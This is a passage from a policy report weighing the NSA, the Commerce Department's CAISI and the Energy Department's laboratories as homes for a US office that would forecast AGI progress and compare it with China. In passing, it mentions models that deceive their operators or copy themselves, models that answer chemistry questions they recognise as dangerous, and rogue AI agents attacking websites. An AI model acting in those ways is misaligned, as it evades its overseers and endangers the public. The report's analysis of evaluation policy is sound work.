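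An assessment office could do much of its work within these limits, because developers can voluntarily share their test results and computing plans. The early-access program already relies on consent, but companies can withdraw it. A developer that had quietly pulled far ahead of its competitors would have the most valuable information and perhaps the strongest reason to keep it private.

Intelligence analysts also traditionally study foreign forces and leave American ones to the Pentagon, so comparing the two would be unfamiliar work. Contact with technology companies is politically risky. When Gabbard cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, ODNI issued a fact sheet attacking the center's past dealings with Twitter, Facebook and Google, and suggested that officials might have used them to "weaponize intelligence against Americans". Analysts may therefore be reluctant to speak with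 AI developers every week.

The privacy organization EPIC dismisses NSPM-11's assurances about constitutional rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The NSA seems less hesitant than ODNI. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He described extensive conversations with the leading developers and promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI was legal. But Kosiba was talking about using and testing models, which an agency can do for years without asking where a company will be in 2030.

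Congress could make the limits clearer by writing the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, as Nguyen and Horowitz argue it should in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer and also served on the National Intelligence Council. A law might reassure developers more than a memorandum that the next president can replace.

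### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is flawed, for example because testers gave a model the wrong tools and so judged it harmless, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch the mistake. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute made a similar complaint from the developers' perspective, that a company can refuse to share its model early but can't see or contest the test behind the label.

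The federation would bring in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which contractors run for the government. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The government would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that another step would take time and resources. That step would be hard to fit into a 30-day review.

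The federation's criticism is persuasive as far as testing goes. Defenders of the current arrangement could point out that the director must consult other officials, but those officials might have no staff who could rerun the tests. Defenders could also say that a secret test is harder to cheat, but secrecy is no reason to keep out experts who have security clearances.

One reason to keep the long-range forecasters apart from the testers, perhaps by putting them under the DNI instead of in the NSA, is that the NSA is also a customer of the AI industry. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported that the agency was trying out Anthropic's Mythos model on US military networks and looking for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency that relies on a company's model for such work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Forecasters who worked elsewhere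 would find it easier to report that the same model was becoming dangerous.

### The unpublished testing framework

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework for early access by the August 1 deadline, but it has not published the document. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. The government would keep the models it reviews in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log those employees' access. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review.

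Officials encouraged developers to share models as close to release as possible. That makes sense for a security check, since a half-trained model may behave differently from the finished one, but it is bad for forecasting. The executive order would have let companies share models still under development, which could show how quickly abilities are improving.

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at an August 4 meeting on the framework (Forlini, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Later that month, however, Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model, so it was still unclear whether the program was operating.

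More than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked for the release of the White House AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats pressed the White House about it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act.

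On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages. The government's list of those records, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The exemptions the government claimed for that document include one for classified information. But in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). Officials may have classified part of it, or the White House official may have been wrong.

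### How the intelligence agencies do on the four tests

The agencies have better access to developer data than the rest of the Pentagon, but that access is patchy. By April 2026 the NSA was one of the few agencies that could use Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5, when the Commerce Department put export controls on it. Companies that join the voluntary program may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order does not require them to reveal their training plans or how much of their research is now done by AI. If a company told the government it had built AGI, the NSA might already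 have tested the company's previous model but would probably not have followed the new one's progress.

The agencies have strong technical staff in some subjects, but their expertise in others is uncertain. The NSA has long employed large numbers of mathematicians and computer scientists, and Kosiba says it has used AI for decades. Its experts could judge a claim that a model had broken a cipher. They may be less able to judge whether a model can run an AI research program, since frontier AI is, according to Nguyen, a technology that the government "did not design" and "cannot replicate". NSPM-11 encourages special pay for technical experts and would create a reserve of outside talent, but neither measure alone would replace the forecasters who left ODNI.

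Access to classified information is the agencies' greatest strength, but the secrecy it requires is a serious weakness. No other candidate could so easily compare a company's claim with secret reporting on China. *Global Trends* showed that the agencies could also write for the public, but they have since stopped, and the fight over the testing framework suggests that publication is not a priority. The secrecy may be spreading to the Commerce Department's AI center. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its test results after the June order (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). An office that relied on the NSA's results might have to keep most of its own reasoning secret.

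The agencies do best on policy reach. They brief the President regularly, and their estimates go to the departments responsible for defense, diplomacy, trade and energy. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) also leads the Super Intelligence Force. Analysts are not supposed to recommend policies, which suits an office whose job is to set out the choices. But the agencies report to the President through the DNI, and in 2025 that gave Gabbard, as DNI, the power to stop *Global Trends* before its public release.

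## The case for the Commerce Department's AI center

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, already has access that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to negotiate. Five leading developers have agreed to let its staff test their models, in some cases before release. The staff have also run the same tests on American and Chinese models and measured the gap between them in months. CAISI is a civilian office that issues no rules or licenses, so companies risk less by talking to it. But it is tiny. In 2026 it lost two directors, and White House officials told it to stop publishing reports on the models it tests.

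### Three names in three years

According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the Commerce Department created the center as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

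The center's staff kept testing models even though observers expected the center to shift from making AI safer to speeding it up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the administration's new term for AI.

In 2025 the administration renamed the center but kept it open, while closing ONA and the group that wrote *Global Trends*. Model testing seems to have support in both parties, though that support may depend on what the work is called.

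### What the developers have agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first security testing agreements with the center in August 2024, and the center has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026.

The agreements let the center test models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure, for example, how well a model writes malicious code when the public version would refuse. Experts from other agencies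 can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

House members seeking more money for the center argued in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that NIST has been a "trusted and impartial leader" on technical standards for over a century. Senator Ted Budd likewise called its experts a trusted resource for developers, in a letter reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The companies' behavior is better evidence than either letter, because a developer that gives the center a model with its safeguards off is trusting the center not to leak or misuse it.

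CAISI also has no stake in the models it tests. It mostly tests AI, while the Pentagon and the NSA are customers of AI developers. The legal limits on spying on American companies matter less for CAISI because it asks for information openly.

CAISI does not regulate, but it belongs to a department that does. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before the model went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Even so, a developer's lawyers might hesitate to share bad results with an office whose parent department can block the company's sales.

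The agreements are also voluntary, and outsiders know little about their terms. In May the department removed the description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, and Transformer found no explanation. NIST's announcement mentions models, research and information-sharing, but not training plans, computing use or the share of a company's research that AI now does, which is the information a long-range office would need most.

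### Measuring the gap with China

The center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, is the closest it has come to publishing a net assessment. The center, then publishing as CAISI, tested the model in April on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI 2026).

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 (US) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) |
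|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32%, estimated from a sample |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

The staff combined such different tests using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. They treated each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where the function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. They then computed the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

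On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The staff then found that the American model DeepSeek's most resembled was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American ones that were only two months old. The center's tests included some that were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on them, and the staff chose the full set before seeing the results. A government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought China was about six months closer to the US than the center found.

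Two more reports on Chinese models followed in July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model's overall ability as equal to that of an American model released six months before it, and its hacking ability as equal to that of one released four months before it.

The center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the other model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. In one test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to break into.

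The lags of eight months in May and six in July are weak evidence of a shrinking lead, because they come from different Chinese companies and slightly different tests. The published scores for GLM-5.2 leave out the abstract reasoning test, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and add a hacking test. An analyst would want several years of results on the same tests before telling the President that China was catching up.

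The change in costs may matter as much. In September 2025 the center found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost as well as performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. By spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. If industries around the world adopt cheap Chinese models, an eight-month American lead on hard tests might matter less than it appears.

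### Two directors and a halt to publication

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since.

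In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409. The center was to continue testing internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, linked the pause to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

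Budd wrote to the White House on June 30 asking it to let the center publish again. The center's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the halt was not total. The halt may have applied mainly to reports about American models, although the GLM-5.2 report includes American models' scores for comparison.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask why the directors had left, why officials had blocked the reports, and whether the center would still test Chinese models for propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026). In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to study both and publish the results where appropriate, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

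Some of the center's testing work still reaches the public through other organizations. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, which it had developed with CAISSI. It contains 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. When Scale tested about 30 models on it, they often recognized that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In July, NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

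### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department for the change.

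The arrangement still seemed informal in November. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. None of the reports describes an altered finding, but Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the halt to publication. So the White House could already keep the center's results from the public before any move.

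Others argue that the center would gain prominence and perhaps money. The argument about prominence is a good one. The administration's debate over what to do about Mythos and Fable was mostly among people close to the President, and the center played only a peripheral part. Its position inside the Commerce Department had also caused delays. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the center tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

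The case for more money is weaker because Congress sets the budget. Kratsios told a House committee in July that the center could use more resources, but its annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

The trade might be worth making for model testing, because an official who must decide this week whether a model is safe needs the results quickly, whether or not anyone publishes them. The trade would do more harm to a long-range office, which might have to tell the President that the administration's own policy was helping China.

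### Could a testing center look years ahead?

The center's testers have data on which to base forecasts. They used results from 35 models to draw the trend lines in the DeepSeek report, and they can add results whenever a developer sends them a new model. The public trend lines cover only released models. An analyst working with the testers could check whether unreleased American models were improving faster, which might reveal a lead that nobody outside the companies could otherwise see.

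But a lag in months is only the start of an assessment. Whether an eight-month US lead in 2028 would matter depends on how quickly each country's military puts AI to use, how much electricity each country can supply, and whether the leading company's AI has begun to speed up the company's own research. The center's model reports do not address these questions, which fall outside their purpose.

The testers' schedule is another problem, because a model can arrive days before its release and other work then has to wait. ONA's analysts had no such interruptions. NIST's reputation also depends on measurements that other scientists can repeat. Forecasting might fit poorly with that, because nobody can repeat a judgment about what the Chinese government will want in 2035.

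A separate unit within CAISI could avoid some of these problems. A dozen analysts with their own budget could use the testers' results without doing any testing themselves. If the unit cost as much as ONA did, Congress would have to at least double the center's allocation.

### Money and the bills in Congress

CAISI received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer calculated that CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, because it is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. The British institute's budget is almost six times that amount. The British institute also has more than three times the staff, and headcount is the best available guide to CAISI's size.

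Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored one bill to put the center into law and helped draft another.

| | CAISSI now | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department's decision | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Annual money | $10 million, plus the loan | Up to $20 million, 2027–2032 | Up to $100 million |
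| Location | NIST | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce, outside NIST |
| Role | Voluntary testing and research | Much the same | Would also license and oversee private auditors |

The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the bill's $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Either amount would only authorize spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the center could hire.

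If H.R. 9363 became law, a future secretary could not abolish the center by memo, the way Hegseth abolished ONA. That security might help the center recruit. But the bill's main changes would neither require developers to share anything nor require the center to study the long term. The additional $10 million could pay for a small forecasting unit or for more testing, but probably not both.

The Great American AI Act would change the center more, by having it license the auditors that frontier developers would be required to hire. Companies could still ignore the auditors' advice. The center would gain authority but lose part of its appeal as an office that companies can talk to without consequences. The draft stalled over its limits on state AI laws, though Obernolte and his co-author have tried to pass parts of it separately.

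Some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department. They reason that the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with warning people about a profitable product.

### How CAISSI does on the four tests

CAISI has better access to developer data than the Pentagon's steering committee, and more varied access than the NSA's program, which concentrates on hacking. If one of the five companies announced that it had AGI, CAISI's staff would probably have tested its earlier models and might have tested the new one. They would know less about how the company built it or what it planned next. The British institute may be getting more from American developers than CAISI is. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found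 and none from CAISI.

The center's technical staff are strong but few. Transformer reported that many people consider them among the best in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions. The staff could rerun a company's tests and explain the results, which almost no other civilian office could do. Kratsios admits that people with these skills can easily earn more in industry, and he wants to bring them in for short tours of duty. That would suit testing better than long-range assessment, which depends on people who stay for years. The center would also have to hire specialists on China, defense and energy.

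The center's great advantage over the intelligence agencies used to be that it could test models in classified settings and still publish its methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticize them. Since June, however, it has needed White House officials' permission for at least some reports. It would also have to get secret reporting on China from the intelligence agencies, because its agreements with developers don't provide it.

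Policy reach was the center's weakest point while it reported only through the Commerce Department. Lutnick could act on a finding about export controls, but he had no say over war plans or power stations. Kratsios and Cairncross work with more departments and are closer to the President, so the center's informal link to the White House through them should widen that reach. But the link depends on both of them staying interested, and the center has had no permanent director since July to argue for its findings.

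## The case for the Energy Department's laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories have much of what CAISI lacks: thousands of scientists with security clearances, secure buildings, and some of the largest computers the government owns. Their staff have also spent decades assessing nuclear weapons in secret and sending their conclusions to the President. A Senate bill would let the department demand AI developers' code and training data. But the laboratories' staff know more about nuclear weapons than about AI, the department works closely with the companies it would have to assess, and the bill looks unlikely to pass soon.

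### Who owns and runs the laboratories

The department owns 17 national laboratories. Contractors, usually universities, companies or partnerships between the two, run 16 of them. Most of their staff are therefore not civil servants, and the laboratories can pay them more than a federal agency could. These 16 are FFRDCs, like MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the department, maintains US nuclear weapons and tries to stop other countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons. It oversees three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California. Staff who handle weapon designs hold the department's "Q" clearance, roughly equal to top secret. An AGI office at Livermore could borrow cleared scientists on its first day, while a new recruit at the Pentagon might wait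 months for a clearance.

Some of the laboratories' older work resembles what an AGI office would do. Livermore's analysts have studied foreign nuclear weapons programs since the 1960s. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on national security, staff now use AI tools to find signs of secret nuclear work in huge amounts of data. Few people are better prepared to answer Senator Banks's question about detecting a secret Chinese AI project. The department also knows more than any other about electricity supply, which could limit how fast the US or China builds data centers.

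### How the stockpile assessment works

The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so it no longer checks warheads by exploding them. Instead, the directors of the three weapons laboratories judge each year whether the weapons are still safe and would work. These annual judgments are the best evidence that laboratory staff can give independent judgments on a subject that matters to a president.

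Under the law, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, each director first assesses the weapon types their laboratory is responsible for. A "red team", which must include experts from both other weapons laboratories, then challenges the assessment. NNSA can also ask experts from a rival laboratory to repeat the calculations with full access to the test data. By December 1, the director reports the results, the red team's criticisms, and anything that made the weapons harder to judge. The director must also say whether the country needs to resume underground testing to settle a problem.

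The Secretaries of Defense and Energy can comment on the reports but must send them to the President "without change" by February 1. The President has until March 15 to forward them to Congress. If the President misses that deadline, the directors must brief the defense committees themselves by the end of the month.

In an AGI assessment, Livermore's director might judge that AI will probably be able to do most AI research by 2029. Experts from Los Alamos and Sandia might object that the forecast relies too heavily on one company's tests. The President would receive both the forecast and the objection. A Secretary who disliked the conclusion could add a note saying so but could not stop the report. Neither ONA nor *Global Trends*, which Gabbard stopped, had that protection.

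The people who do this work seem to take it seriously. In *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, Mason (2021) wrote as director of Los Alamos that his laboratory had completed the assessment for 25 years. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons’ reliability*, staff across Sandia work on the evidence all year, and experts inside and outside the laboratory review it. These are the laboratories' own accounts, and outsiders cannot compare them with the secret reports.

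AGI would be much harder to assess than warheads. Laboratory scientists designed the warheads, can take them apart, and have data from about a thousand nuclear tests. They did not build the leading AI models, and nobody has data on an earlier AGI. Warheads also age slowly, so their assessments can take longer. In 2007 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that one annual assessment took about 14 months. Congress has since changed the deadlines, but an AGI forecast that took nearly that long would be out of date by the time it reached the President.

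Secrecy is another problem. The law requires the reports to the President to be in classified form only, which makes sense for faults in warheads, but an AGI office would need to work faster and publish a version of its findings. It should still copy the rule that prevents the authors' superiors from changing the text.

### Testing AI for nuclear dangers

NNSA experts began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet, by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of them. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

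A company cannot determine alone whether its model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. If the model describes a plausible way to build one, only someone who knows real designs can tell whether it would work, and even answering "yes" to the company's engineers might give away a secret.

NNSA, the national laboratories and Anthropic then built a classifier, an AI system that sorts harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones. It should let through a student asking how a reactor works, but not someone asking how to enrich uranium for a bomb. The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, and the company now uses it on real conversations with Claude.

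The laboratories' testing has extended beyond nuclear dangers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of the biological risks of OpenAI's models. In an agreement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Energy (2024) said it would lead nuclear and radiological testing of AI models before and after release, and test for chemical and biological threats. It offered Commerce Department staff the use of its supercomputers and, for those with clearances, its classified cloud systems. The laboratories could therefore help CAISI without taking over its job.

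The instructions behind this work have weakened. In his *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* (NSM-25), President Biden directed NNSA to develop rapid, systematic testing of AI models for nuclear risks. The White House rescinded that memorandum with NSPM-11, which does not repeat the order, although a classified annex might. NSPM-11 assigns the NSA and the DNI to standardize national security tests for AI. NNSA can still test models by agreement with their developers.

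All of this work is model evaluation, mostly of whether AI could help develop weapons. Several years of results would be useful to a forecaster because they could show when models moved from repeating textbook material to solving problems that had held back real weapons programs. But they would not show how fast AI was improving at AI research, or how China would respond to that improvement.

### The Genesis Mission and its computers

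The department's main AI program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). The program had 297 projects by October 2026. The latest 12 large awards total $159 million, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One funds a computer model of a fusion machine, and another funds faster calculations in particle physics. These projects use AI for science and do not study where AI itself is heading.

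The computers might be more useful to an AGI office than the projects. According to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn 2026), the department's supercomputers can perform more than 4 zettaflops, or 4 billion trillion low-precision calculations a second. At that speed, they would need about seven hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, the Senate bill's threshold for an advanced AI system. They could not do this in practice because the machines are at different sites, training never runs at full speed, and other scientists need them.

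Even a small share of the laboratories' computing capacity would let an office run its own experiments. If a developer claimed that a new training method had doubled the pace of progress, laboratory staff could train a series of small models with and without the method rather than rely on the company's graphs. The department is also adding capacity. NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform.

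NSPM-11 ordered a roadmap, due within 90 days, for giving the national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include new high-security AI computing centers and an AI test range. The range might let officials watch an AI agent defend a copy of a power company's network, where a mistake would not cause a blackout. The laboratories have suitable land, guards and power connections, but the memorandum does not guarantee them the range. The President's science adviser and the budget director lead the planning, and the Secretary of Energy is one of several officials they work with. Congress would have to provide the money.

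### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to give the Energy Department a much larger role. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Secretary of Energy set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of becoming law. The program would cover any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

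Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a system's code, training data, weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) and details of its design and training. Nobody could release a covered system without complying. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day. A rich company might pay that, since $365 million a year is less than 0.4% of the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, but a ban on releasing its next model would hurt it far more.

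The bill's list covers some kinds of developer data better than others.

| What a long-range office would want | What the bill would provide |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Code and weights, on request |
| Internal test results | Not listed, though the Secretary could argue that the program needs them |
| Training plans | Details of a covered system's training, but not plans for the next one |
| Computing use | Not listed; the department would propose ways to monitor it |
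| How much of the company's research AI does | Not listed; the department would report on whether tested models can automate AI development |

A company that kept a powerful model for its own use would not break the ban on release, because under the bill a model is deployed only when it leaves the developer's custody. The duty to share information might still apply. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, but only for a system meant for use in commerce, and the company's lawyers could argue that an internal research model is not meant for that. This is the most important ambiguity in the bill for long-range assessment, since the most capable models may be internal.

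Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI, and update it at least once a year. The plan would cover trends in the test results, including signs that models deceive their operators, copy themselves or automate AI research. The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and propose ways to control it, possibly including nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

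MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill partly because it would give the government "situational awareness" of a fast-changing field. The point is sound, although MIRI, a research institute that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, is not neutral. Under the bill, the department would know more about American developers than any other candidate does now.

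But the bill is a plan for testing and regulation that includes some long-range assessment. It doesn't require a comparison with China. It authorizes no money, so the program would compete with the department's other work for funding. The computing threshold is also hard to change. If developers learned to build a dangerous model with half as much computing, the Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution before the change took effect.

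The bill's prospects are poor. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chairs a Senate Commerce subcommittee, became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might help the bill get a hearing but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it. Blackburn's office has also drafted a larger bill that contains an evaluation program of the same name.

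In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, citing attacks by rogue AI agents on public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled the House would not act on AI before the election, and that President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Wider Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

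### Could the department judge its own partners?

The Energy Department wants AI to succeed and needs the developers' help. It launched a consortium that brings companies into the Genesis Mission (Department of Energy, 2026), and it is building supercomputers with AMD, Oracle and NVIDIA (Department of Energy, *DOE Genesis Mission Launched*, 2026). Congress also gave the department $150 million to develop AI models with industry (CSIS, *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*). If an assessment office at Los Alamos concluded that OpenAI's next model was too dangerous to use, it would be criticizing a company whose models already run on the laboratory's supercomputer, Venado.

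Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 over a similar conflict, because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress gave its safety work to a new commission and its research work, including the laboratories, to an agency that soon became part of the Energy Department.

Defenders could reply that an assessment office would not license anything, and that its staff need to use the models to understand them. They could add that the weapons laboratories already judge their own products, with rivals checking their work. This reply is fair for an office that only writes forecasts, but weaker for the Hawley-Blumenthal program, which would also recommend licensing rules for the department's partners. The rule that protects the directors' nuclear reports does not cover AI. Without a similar rule for AI, a contractor that wanted to keep its contract and its share of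 the Genesis money would have reasons to soften its assessments.

The laboratories' expertise is also a poor match for some of the office's work. A physicist who uses AI to design a reactor may not know how a company trains a frontier model, or whether AI could soon run that company's research. Understanding how China's leaders think about AI takes a different kind of expertise.

The laboratories' gap in AI expertise may be narrowing. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* reports that more than 1,000 scientists from nine laboratories tested frontier models on problems in their own fields. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* points out that the mission's challenges will require more than off-the-shelf language models. The laboratories will therefore probably have to develop more AI expertise of their own, but most of it will be in applying AI to science.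 An AGI office would still have to hire people who have trained frontier models, along with specialists on China and military strategy.

The department has little influence outside nuclear and energy policy. The Secretary of Energy cannot change export controls or war plans, but he sits on the National Security Council, where he could present a finding to the President and the other secretaries. NASA, the Pentagon, the Department of Health and Human Services and others have also joined the Genesis Mission, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. But they joined to do research, and they may share data on new materials yet still ignore the laboratories' advice on chip exports.

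### How the laboratories do on the four tests

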